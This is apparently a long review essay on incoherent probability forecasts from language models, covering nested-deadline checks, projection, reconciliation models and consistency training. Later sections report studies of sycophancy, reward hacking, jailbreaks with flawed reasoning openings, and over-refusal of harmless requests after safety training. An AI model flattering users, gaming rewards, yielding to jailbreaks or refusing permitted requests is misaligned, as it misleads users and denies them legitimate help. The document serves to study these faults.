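A tester could separate copying from a preference for fit by inserting 30%, 20% and 10% as the model's answers for the first three years and asking about the fourth. Copying would give about 10%, and continuing the pattern would give a lower number. A model that applied monotonicity would answer at least 30%, or point out that the earlier answers cannot all be right. Several causes may operate at once, so a mixed result would not be surprising.

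### A pull towards 50%

There is also a theory in which incoherent answers come from the way a model forms each probability, even if every question has its own session. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events in 2025. Half concerned the weather in England, and half concerned politics, technology and similar subjects. The researchers combined the answers into eight expressions that should equal zero. Two of them are

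*Z*₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

*Z*₃ = P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

These are the rules behind the AndOr and But checks of Paleka and colleagues. Expressions with equal numbers of positive and negative terms, such as *Z*₁, averaged close to zero. Those with one extra positive term, such as *Z*₃, averaged above zero, and those with two extra averaged higher still. People's errors in experiments follow the same pattern. The larger models' values were closer to zero than the smaller models', but no model was fully coherent.

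A pull towards 50% would explain this. In the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment, a person imagines *N* cases, counts how often the event happens and combines the result with a prior assumption that favours neither outcome. If the person's underlying probability is *θ* and the strength of the prior is *β*, the average answer is

(*Nθ* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*).

Every answer contains the extra amount *β*/(*N* + 2*β*). These amounts cancel in *Z*₁, where two are added and two subtracted, but one is left over in *Z*₃, where two are added and only one is subtracted. With *N* = 10 and *β* = 1, *Z*₃ would average about 8.3 percentage points above zero. The arithmetic is the same as for the pull towards 70% after the gut-feeling note, but here no note is involved.

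Zhu and Griffiths suggest that next-word training produces this pull. Under certain assumptions, a model's prediction of the next word *w* is an average over possible values of *θ*, weighted by how probable each value is given the prompt:

*p*(*w* | prompt) = ∫ *p*(*w* | *θ*) *p*(*θ* | prompt) d*θ*.

This has the same form as the Bayesian calculation in the Sampler, but the link is still a conjecture. One of the assumptions, that the order of the data doesn't matter, is not strictly true of words in a sentence, as the paper acknowledges. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, predicts the same pattern of errors. Both OpenAI models had further training after pretraining, so the experiment cannot show which stage was responsible. The human results concern combinations of events rather than deadlines, so they cannot show whether people pay too little attention to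 the length of a period.

The Sampler predicts occasional contradictions between answers about nested deadlines. With the same *N* and *β*, the constant-hazard answers of 10%, 19% and 27.1% become 16.7%, 24.2% and 30.9% on average, still in the right order. But single answers vary around these averages, and if the model draws a separate set of ten cases for each question, its two-year answer will be lower than its one-year answer about 18% of the time.

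Averaging many answers should then remove most of the contradictions. Setting the temperature to 0 should do the same if the most probable answer is close to the average, as Zhu and Griffiths assume. Results from other experiments don't fit this well. GPT-OSS-120B mostly repeated the same incompatible numbers from run to run, and averaging helped only a little. GPT-3.5-turbo had more strong monotonicity violations at temperature 0 than at 0.5.

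## Prompting for consistent answers and correcting the numbers afterwards

To get consistent answers, a user can change the prompt or adjust the numbers afterwards, without retraining the forecasting model. The simplest change is to ask all the questions in one prompt, which almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. But people often ask about a new deadline weeks after the first one, in a different session, so they also need other methods.

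### Splitting the period into intervals

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested an instruction written for questions with deadlines. The model must divide the time before the deadline into shorter periods, estimate a probability for each, and combine them, "considering how probabilities compound over time". This was one of 37 variations on a plain request for a percentage. Each was tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, using 100 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction markets and public datasets such as economic statistics.

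The interval instruction lowered the Brier score by 0.008, when the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. This improvement is far from statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. A simpler analysis, which ignored the repeated use of the same questions and models, gave an improvement of 0.013, also not significant. In the main analysis, no prompt variation made the forecasts significantly more accurate, and two made them significantly less accurate. One of those two told the model to start from a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule, so an instruction to follow the rules of probability can make forecasts worse.

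This is weak evidence about nested deadlines, because Schoenegger and colleagues measured accuracy, not consistency. The instruction also didn't suit many of the questions. One asked whether the average temperature at a French weather station would be higher on 15 December 2024 than on 8 December. The answer depends on the weather on two particular days, so there is no event that might happen in one interval or another. The instruction makes more sense for a question such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024, but that question had only about three weeks left.

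Even on a suitable question, the instruction can't prevent contradictions between sessions, because the model makes up new estimates each time, as it did for the Everest climbers. It might assume a 10% risk per year when asked about two years and get 19%, then assume 6% per year when asked about three years and get 16.9%.

With a more recent prompt, the model considers several deadlines within one session. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, which presents a system that writes forecasting questions and later works out the answers. The system includes a simple forecaster that checks whether a question is trivial. If the question is whether a company will go bankrupt within three months, the forecaster's prompt includes a suggestion to also forecast the next one, two and five years. This is meant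 to counter scope insensitivity, the tendency to give much the same answer however long the period is.

The prompt gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of bankruptcy within 12 months at 40%. The forecaster might give it 10% within three months, or 25% if the danger is greatest in the near term. With a constant hazard, the three-month figure would be 1 − 0.6^(1/4), or about 12%. The 10% is a quarter of 40%, and implies a risk that rises slightly over the year. The 25% implies a 20% chance of bankruptcy in the remaining nine months if the company survives the first three. All three figures are coherent with the 40%, and the prompt leaves the choice to the model.

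The model outputs only its answer to the original question. Its forecasts for other periods stay in its reasoning, so a second session could start from different forecasts. The paper's accuracy results also do not isolate the effect of this instruction, because they come from a separate two-step forecaster with its own prompt.

Bosse and colleagues tested another kind of decomposition. For each of 500 questions, a model wrote three to five subquestions, researched them and forecast their answers before Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast. The subquestions could be about anything relevant and did not have to divide up the time before a deadline. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. They call this significant in the abstract, but the improvement appeared in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions, just short of the usual 95%. The model also researched the subquestions two days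 after the main research, so the forecaster had more information as well as a different procedure.

### Asking for the risk in each year

There is a way to guarantee monotonicity with a prompt and a little ordinary software. The user asks the model once for the hazard in each year, assuming that the event hasn't happened before. The software then calculates every cumulative probability from the same list:

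*F*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ).

The product is the chance of getting through all *n* years without the event. Each extra year multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, so it can't rise and *F* can't fall, even if the hazards go up and down from year to year. For example, yearly hazards of 10%, 5% and 20% give *F* values of 10%, 14.5% and 31.6%.

The guarantee doesn't make the curve accurate. Hazards of 50% a year also produce a monotone curve, with cumulative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 87.5%. The model can also misread the question. If it gives the chance that the *first* conflict begins in each year, a constant 10% hazard comes out as 10%, 9% and 8.1%. The software would treat these as hazards and calculate 24.7% for three years instead of the correct 27.1%, and no check on the resulting curve would catch the mistake.

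Asking for hazards can make some errors much worse. Zhu and Griffiths proposed that models' probabilities are pulled towards 50%, which matters most for small numbers. If the true hazard is 1% a year, the chance of the event within ten years is 9.6%. With the same illustrative settings as before (*N* = 10 and *β* = 1), a model asked directly about ten years would answer 16.3% on average. Asked about a single year, it would answer 9.2%, which compounds to 61.8% over ten years, more than six times the true probability. Real models may handle small risks better than this, but anyone using the method should compare the long-term figure with a direct answer. A large gap means that at least one of the two figures is wrong, although it doesn't show which to trust.

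### Moving to the nearest sequence that never falls

Often the answers have already been collected and can only be adjusted. The standard method is projection, which replaces an incoherent set of numbers with the nearest coherent set. "Nearest" usually means the smallest sum of squared changes.

The calculation for nested deadlines is easy to do by hand. You go through the answers from the earliest deadline to the latest, and whenever one is lower than the one before, you replace both with their average. If the new average is lower than the number before it, you include that number in the average too, and continue until no number is lower than the one before it.

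Take 10%, 8%, 15% and 12% for one to four years. The 8% is lower than the 10%, so both become 9%. The 15% is higher than 9%, so it can stay for now. The 12% is lower than the 15%, so both become 13.5%. This is still above 9%, and the result is 9%, 9%, 13.5% and 13.5%. (If the last answer had been 2%, the average of 15% and 2% would have been 8.5%, which is below 9%. All four answers would then have become 8.75%.)

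| Deadline | Stated probability | Implied hazard | After projection | Implied hazard after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Two years | 8% | −2.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Three years | 15% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Four years | 12% | −3.5% | 13.5% | 0% |

The corrected answers have no negative hazards, but they implausibly imply that a nuclear conflict could begin in the first or third year and has no chance of beginning in the second or fourth. This happens because projection changes the numbers only as much as monotonicity requires, and a monotonic sequence can have flat stretches. One could require the probability to rise by some minimum amount every year, but the rules of probability don't determine that amount, so it would have to come from a view about nuclear risk.

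Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every outcome. Under squared error, projection finds such a forecast. If no conflict begins within four years, the total penalty for the four answers falls from 0.0533 to about 0.0527, and it falls by at least as much in every other outcome. But this guarantee covers only the total penalty. Projection raised the second answer from 8% to 9%, so that answer scores worse if no conflict begins within two years.

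### Which number is wrong?

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election to show why this matters. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by 5% has also won by 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Raising the first to 50%, lowering the second to 40%, or projecting both to 45% would each make the forecasts coherent.

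If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, projection halves both errors, from ten points to five. If they are 40% and 30%, projection adds a five-point error to the first forecast, which was exactly right, and reduces the second forecast's error from 20 points to 15. The total squared error still falls, as guaranteed, but someone who needed only the first forecast now has a worse one.

The contradiction is the same in both cases, so it can't show which repair is best, or even that one of the numbers is right. The same is true of nested deadlines. If a model gives 10% for one year and 8% for two, the first answer could be too high, the second too low, or both badly wrong. Choosing between these possibilities takes further evidence, such as how reliable each answer is or what reasons the model gave.

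### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues tried to correct forecasts using only their logical relations. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, generates related questions to form one of the consistency checks, and asks an ordinary forecaster about all of them. It then calculates where a trader would move the prices in the logarithmic market to secure the largest guaranteed profit. The resulting prices are coherent, and the program returns the one for the original question. If the forecaster answers 10% and 8%, the program returns about 8.95%, close to the 9% that projection gives.

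This doesn't make the program's answers consistent, because it generates a new set of related questions each time. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the first question, the program combines the 50% and the 60% and returns about 55%. For the first paraphrase, it combines the 60% and the 70% and returns about 65%, so the two answers are still ten points apart.

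Applying the correction repeatedly should help, so they ran up to four rounds, each correcting the previous round's answers. With pairs of questions, every round doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take 16 forecasts for a single answer. Partly because the method needs so many forecasts, they tested it only on GPT-4o mini and only with the Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks.

GPT-4o mini became more consistent on whichever check the program used, and extra rounds increased the gain. Consistency improved most on Negation and least on ExpEvidence. Using Negation and Paraphrase together improved both. But correcting for one check did not reliably improve consistency on the others, and accuracy did not reliably improve. The researchers never used the program to correct for Consequence, the check that includes nested deadlines.

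The lack of any gain in accuracy makes sense if the answers share the same errors. A model that has misunderstood a political situation will probably misjudge both an event and its negation, and a compromise between the two answers will still reflect the misunderstanding. Combining answers helps more when their errors are independent and partly cancel out.

### Reconciling forecasts by reading the reasons

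Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to use the evidence behind each forecast as well as the probability. Their original forecaster was GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, with web search. It could find only sources published before the question, and it could not visit prediction markets. For each question, it gave a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties.

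For each question in ForecastBench, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of related questions. A cluster could include the opposite of the original question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of nested events. Another model rejected clusters with faulty logic, and the researchers checked 150 of the clusters it had approved and found no mistakes. The average cluster in the test set had about seven questions. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately.

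The second model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model with public weights. Its prompt contained all the questions in a cluster, with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning. It then answered "yes" or "no" to one of the questions, and the researchers used the token probabilities of those two words as the corrected forecast. Each question in the cluster needed its own prompt, so the procedure did not guarantee that the corrected forecasts would be consistent with each other.

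Agreement had to come from the training, which minimised a loss with three parts:

*L* = 0.33 *L*(Brier) + 0.34 *L*(proximity) + 0.33 *L*(consistency).

The first part is the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes were known. The proximity part is the mean squared difference between the corrected forecasts and GPT-5.1's, which discourages large changes. It also covers the generated questions, most of which had no recorded outcome. The consistency part penalises broken rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the penalty is the square of the difference between their sum and 100%.

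Nested events get a hinge penalty, which counts movement in the wrong direction and ignores movement in the right one. For a chain of *k* events arranged from the most specific to the most general, it is

*ℓ* = (1/(*k* − 1)) Σᵣ max(*p*ᵣ − *p*ᵣ₊₁, 0).

For probabilities of 10%, 8%, 15% and 12%, the three steps contribute 0.02, 0 and 0.03, so the penalty is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Yuan and colleagues gave this penalty five times the weight of the other two consistency penalties. That makes some sense, because the other two are squared and their values are therefore on a different scale. A chain that never falls has a penalty of zero, even if it is flat.

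The training questions had all resolved before March 2026. The test used 243 prediction-market questions and 1,344 questions from datasets, all released between 10 May and 5 July 2026, after Qwen3.6 came out. The two groups count equally in the results, which are averages over three training runs.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | After correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1517 | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
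| Monotonicity violation (average drop) | 0.0186 | 0.0032 | −82.5% |
| Negation (squared error) | 0.0468 | 0.0052 | −88.9% |
| Sets of alternatives (squared error) | 0.2237 | 0.0220 | −90.2% |

GPT-5.1 was still inconsistent, despite being a capable model with web search. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points, based on the square root of the negation error. Its monotonicity error was much smaller, at 1.9 points, but that is an average over all neighbouring pairs in the chains, with correctly ordered pairs counted as zero. It could reflect small drops in every pair or large drops in a few.

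GPT-5.1 was also less accurate on the opposite questions, with a Brier score of 0.176 against 0.152 on the originals. A perfectly consistent forecaster would get the same score on both, because an event and its opposite carry the same information. When one version is usually worse, a simple average gives its answers too much weight, as in the election example.

### Where the accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with several simpler ones and removed parts of it to see what each contributed. All changes in this table are relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

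| Method | Brier score | Monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 revises all the probabilities together | +4.0% | −100% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79.4% |
| Full method without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −37.4% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −49.8% |
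| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the trained Qwen model | −5.8% | −2.2% |

Projection removed every violation and made the forecasts slightly more accurate, though the gain was less than a third of the full method's. Even this gain was not certain in advance, because the guarantee applies to whole clusters rather than to the original questions alone, which are all the Brier score covers. Without the reasoning, the trained model did about as well as projection, which supports the view that the probabilities alone contain little information about which of them to change.

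GPT-5.1 received a whole cluster with a list of the rules and revised all the probabilities at once. The new probabilities followed every rule but were less accurate than the originals. The prompt included an instruction not to make arbitrary adjustments just for consistency, but it left out the original reasoning, so the model had to judge the questions again with less evidence than before.

Untrained GPT-5.1 had the opposite result. Here it received the reasoning and all the related questions, but gave a new probability for only one question at a time. It became more accurate and kept almost all of its monotonicity violations. Seeing related questions together is therefore not enough to make answers consistent if the model still gives each answer separately. (The first prompt also stated the rules explicitly, which may account for some of the difference.)

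The results do not show that consistency itself makes forecasts more accurate. Removing the consistency penalty left the Brier score about the same, and the slight improvement in the table could easily be due to chance. Replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same question did not significantly change accuracy either. Most of the gain seems to have come from reading several sets of reasons and learning from past outcomes. The penalty and the related questions made the forecasts much more consistent without measurably reducing accuracy, which is useful to someone who has to act on several of them.

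Averaging ten forecasts is a strong alternative to the full method because it needs no training and its Brier score was not significantly worse. It also removed about half of GPT-5.1's monotonicity violations, so much of that model's inconsistency was variation between runs. Averaging helped GPT-OSS-120B much less, probably in part because it worked from the same list of returns each time, while GPT-5.1 ran a new web search for each forecast and could find different evidence.

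Yuan and colleagues also tried pushing every forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. This made the Brier score 1.7% worse and increased monotonicity violations by 5.3%. They tested only one fixed strength of correction, so a weaker one might have helped, but the result doesn't support the idea that hedging was this forecaster's main fault.

### Thresholds or deadlines

It isn't clear how much of this applies to nested timeline questions. Yuan and colleagues describe nested events that differ in the margin of victory. They don't say whether any of their chains differ in the deadline, and they don't report separate results for the two kinds of chain.

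ForecastBench repeats some dataset questions with several dates, and the test set includes these versions. But many of them ask whether a quantity will be higher on a given date than it is now. A share price can be up after one month and down after two, so the probability for the later date may correctly be lower. The consistency penalty also did not compare these versions, because each had its own cluster.

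The hinge penalty would work the same way for deadlines as for vote margins. It is harder to say whether the corrected forecasts would be good, because the penalty is zero for forecasts of 9%, 9%, 13.5% and 13.5%, even though they imply two years with no risk. A test on deadlines would need to report the implied hazards as well as the number of reversals.

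## Training on misleading contexts and training for consistency

Asking all the questions at once and correcting the numbers afterwards both leave the forecasting model unchanged, so either method has to be repeated for every new set of questions. Training could instead change the model's initial answers. In 2022, simeon_c suggested doing this through adversarial training on wrong contexts, but he wrote only one sentence about the idea and didn't describe a procedure.

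One procedure would start with a question that has a known answer, such as which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. The answer is Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours. The trainer puts a paragraph about Mercury before the question. The paragraph could falsely claim that Mercury spins faster than any other planet, or it could be accurate but one-sided, saying only that Mercury travels around the Sun faster than any other planet. Either version makes "Mercury" a natural continuation, and the trainer fine-tunes the model to answer "Jupiter" anyway.

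If every training example looked like this, the model might learn to ignore whatever comes before a question, including good evidence. The training set therefore also needs correct paragraphs with information the model hasn't already learned.

The test should use kinds of misleading context that the training left out, because a model may learn to recognise only the format it was trained on. If it was trained on misleading paragraphs, for example, the tester could put the false claim in the user's own question, in a worked example, or in an earlier answer attributed to the model.

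Suppose that in fresh sessions a model gives a nuclear conflict a 10% chance within one year, 15% within two and 20% within three. The trainer writes "40%" into the conversation as the model's own answer for one year, without giving a reason, and asks about two years. The model might answer 45% if the planted figure influences it.

It is less obvious what the trainer should reward. An answer of 15% avoids the planted figure's influence but contradicts the 40% already in the conversation. Training toward a bare "15%" teaches the model to contradict earlier answers without comment. A better target would point out that the 40% had no basis and then give 10% for one year and 15% for two.

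### What to train a forecast towards

Nobody can look up the true probability of a nuclear conflict, unlike the length of Jupiter's day, which astronomers can measure. Even the 15% in the example is only the model's output when nobody has inserted a suggested number into the prompt.

The model's answer in a fresh session is still the easiest target to get. Training towards it can remove the effect of the planted text, but it preserves every other error. If the model answers 10% for one year and 8% for two in fresh sessions, this training will teach it to give the same contradictory pair after a misleading context.

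Actual outcomes can correct such errors. If the true probability of an event is *q* and the model answers *p*, its expected Brier score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The difficulty is that each outcome carries very little information. Suppose that the true probability is 10% for every question in a set, and compare a model that always answers 10% with one that always answers 15%. The first model's expected score is better by only 0.0025 per question, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.03. It takes about 576 independent questions for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error. Three deadlines for the same event count for less than three independent questions, because one war could settle them all.

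For nuclear conflict, a trainer would have to use outcomes from other subjects and hope that the improvement carries over. A 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues, which Andrews cites, gives some reason for optimism. Reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes also reduced violations on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, although the training did not target consistency.

The trainer could also penalise incoherence, which requires neither an outcome nor a clean answer and so works even for deadlines decades away. The penalty would correct 10% followed by 8% for a later deadline, but not 40%, 45% and 50% for successively later deadlines, because those answers are coherent even if the first one had no basis.

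A penalty for changing the answer when the planted text appears would detect the text's influence. But if the penalty treats both answers equally, it can also pull the answer given without the text towards the planted figure. A model that gives 15% without the planted text and 45% with it could avoid the penalty by giving 30% both times. The trainer can prevent this by recording the model's answer without the text before training and using it as a fixed target.

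### Matching the answer without the misleading text

Chua, Rees and colleagues used a fixed target of this kind in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). Their method (BCT) starts with a model's step-by-step answer to an ordinary multiple-choice question. They then add a misleading feature to the question and fine-tune the model to produce its original reasoning and answer. They don't need to know the correct answer, because the target is the model's own response.

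They applied BCT to GPT-3.5-turbo with 10,000 questions in which the user suggested an answer. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct and the model couldn't succeed by always rejecting it. They trained a control model further on its own answers to questions without suggestions.

The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. The test questions came from datasets not used in training.

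| Misleading feature | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer (the feature used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own reply | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Average of eight features not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

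Chua and colleagues report an 86% reduction for the feature used in training and an average reduction of 37% for the others. Part of this came from the extra fine-tuning alone. Compared with the control, the average reduction for the other features was about 29%.

The effects of the two features most like simeon_c's examples fell much less than average. An argument for a wrong answer resembles the one-sided case that came before his factual question about nuclear power, and its effect fell by only 11%. Chua and colleagues suggest that most of the other features push the model towards a particular option, while an argument supplies flawed reasoning for it to copy. An inserted reply resembles a planted first-year percentage, and its effect fell by about a quarter. Training on arguments and inserted replies might reduce their effects more, but the test would then need another kind of misleading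 context.

BCT also did not make the model more consistent across ten paraphrases of the same question. The spread of its answers, measured as entropy, was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control. Learning to disregard a user's suggestion therefore did not make the model more consistent in general, and there is no reason to assume that it would improve the model's answers about successive deadlines.

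As a side effect, accuracy on ordinary questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%. It fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes. The larger drop is a warning sign because the model needed to follow the user's text in those tasks.

BCT needs a version of the prompt without the misleading feature. If that feature is a planted percentage, the trainer can delete it. But when two answers from fresh sessions contradict each other, the prompts contain nothing misleading to delete, so BCT has no better answer to use as a target.

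### The same training on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied BCT to several Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy here means adopting a user's opinion even when it is wrong. The "resists" columns give the percentage of questions on which a model did not choose the user's wrong answer. Accuracy is for the same questions without the user's suggestion.

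| Model | Resists, before | Resists, after BCT | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The gains are about ten points or more for the Gemma models and three for Gemini, which had less room to improve. It is less clear whether the models learned to judge suggestions or merely to avoid them. Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user prefers an incorrect answer. A model that always rejected the user's choice would do well on such prompts and get a perfect score on the test. Some training prompts may have contained correct suggestions, since Irpan and colleagues say they otherwise followed the set-up of Chua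 and colleagues. But only a test with correct suggestions could show whether the models still accept them.

The source of the target answers mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, its accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became less resistant to wrong suggestions. Anyone training a model to forecast should therefore be wary of reusing an older model's probabilities as "clean" answers.

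They also tried training the model's internal activations to be the same with and without the misleading text. This worked about as well as BCT against sycophancy on the Gemma models but had little effect on Gemini, where resistance rose from 86.0% to 86.7%.

In another experiment, they used BCT against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. On one test, the share of successful jailbreaks against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also began to refuse more requests that only looked harmful. On one benchmark, the share of these it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would help. Some of their other training settings reduced helpfulness less, but with a smaller gain in safety.

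This experiment used only prompts where the model had refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken version. Without that filter, BCT could have trained the model to be consistently unsafe. Filtering is much harder for forecasts, since a trainer can recognise a refusal immediately but can't tell whether 15% is a good estimate.

### When consistency makes a bad habit stronger

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested how consistency training affects models that already have faults. They fine-tuned open models to produce 108 versions with deliberate faults, then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT.

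The sycophantic versions had learned from examples in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong. Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often increased it. It worked better against reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. These percentages show how often each behavior decreased, but not by how much.

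It is surprising that BCT did not do better on sycophancy, because its target answers come from prompts without the user's opinion. Africa and Mani say in one place that their version trains on output text and in another that it trains on internal representations, so it may not be quite the same method that worked for Irpan and colleagues. The starting models were also very different, since Irpan and colleagues used ordinary Gemma and Gemini models, which had not been specially trained to agree with users.

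Another method has the model answer a question three times, keeps the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, and trains the model on it. Africa and Mani prove that this selection increases bad behaviour if higher-probability answers by this measure are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be.

This could easily go wrong with a planted percentage. Suppose that half of the model's answers follow the planted 40%, and that these always score higher because they fit the context better. The method would then keep an answer that follows the planted figure unless all three attempts avoided it, so 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the training targets would follow it. Training on them would strengthen the habit that the trainer wanted to remove. (Score differences explained little of what Africa and Mani actually observed. Much of the reduction in reward hacking and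 similar faults came from fine-tuning on the model's own outputs even without selection.)

### Starting from flawed reasoning

The closest implementation of simeon_c's suggestion is RECAP, which Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. The trainer writes a deliberately flawed opening to the model's reasoning and lets the model continue. The model generates several continuations, and reinforcement learning makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward depends only on the final response, and the training doesn't teach the model to produce the flawed opening.

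Peng and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. Another model supplied unsafe openings for the harmful requests, and a version of that model that they had made overcautious supplied openings for the harmless ones. The maths problems had no planted openings. The following results are for the smaller, eight-billion-parameter model.

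| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Same requests after a flawed opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe responses to one set of jailbreaks | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests that look harmful | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy on one set of maths problems | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

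The jailbreak result is the most relevant to the concern that a model learns only the trained format, because those prompts contained no planted reasoning. The improvement also held when the flawed openings in the test came from a different model than those in training. When an attacker told the model to start again and repeated the flawed opening, 97.4% of responses were still safe after three rounds with RECAP, compared with 69.7% with ordinary training.

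Safety was best when only some of the prompts had flawed openings, and Peng and colleagues settled on half. When every safety prompt had one, the model didn't learn to begin safe reasoning on its own. Training on safe openings was worse than using no openings, probably because the model could earn the reward just by continuing them.

However, a model could earn the reward simply by doing the opposite of whatever the planted opening recommended, since these openings recommended answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Mixing some good openings into the training data would make this shortcut harder to learn, and testing with good openings would show whether the trained model still follows good reasoning.

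In a forecasting version, the opening might be "The risk in the first year is about 40%, so over two years it must be higher." The reward would be much less reliable than in the safety experiments, where a judge could assess each response straight away. If the event happened, an answer of 40% would get a better Brier score (0.36) than an answer of 10% (0.81), so the reward on that question would favour following the baseless figure. Only an average over many questions could correct this. Peng and colleagues regard even mathematical reasoning, where the answers are known, as an open problem for their method, because it isn't clear which flawed openings are useful for training.

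### Training on the relation between answers

BCT and RECAP judge one response at a time. In *Position* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues propose training on whole groups of answers. They start from an ordinary training objective *L*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and add a term for consistency:

maximise *L*(*θ*) + *λ* E[*φ*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ)].

The *x*s are related questions and the *y*s are the model's answers to them. The function *φ* gives more consistent answers a higher score, for example 0 if they satisfy the required relation and −1 otherwise, and *λ* sets the weight of this score. Trainers could also make consistency a strict requirement, or train the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers, which is the training counterpart of projection.

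For two successive deadlines, a natural choice for *φ* is the negative of the hinge penalty that Yuan and colleagues used to train their separate reconciliation model. Here the penalty would apply to the forecaster itself.

The penalty is averaged over all the answers the model might give, so it also responds to random variation. Suppose a model is asked about one year and two years in separate sessions, and is equally likely to answer 5% or 15% for one year and 10% or 20% for two. The averages, 10% and 15%, are in the right order. But one time in four the model will answer 15% for one year and 10% for two, a five-point contradiction, so the average penalty is 1.25 percentage points. Training could remove this penalty by making the answers less variable, which would be an improvement. It could also remove it by raising both two-year answers by five points, without any new evidence about the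 risk.

Pres and colleagues recognise that a model can satisfy a consistency requirement with useless answers, for instance by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore recommend combining consistency with ordinary training or limiting how far the model can drift. They also accept that consistency may make a model too rigid when the context ought to matter. Their position paper shows that many existing methods fit the same formula, but it provides no evidence that training on the formula would make a model consistent in general.

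Andrews has a more specific proposal for probabilities. A trainer would generate events with known logical relations, ask the model for their probabilities, and penalise it in proportion to the arbitrage profit from the best Dutch book against them. This needs no labels, so the events could be as far in the future as the trainer likes. He suggests describing the same problem in several ways and having a second model look for questions that expose contradictions. He also recommends keeping the model in one role within each group of questions, since it isn't clear that two different roles should give the same probabilities.

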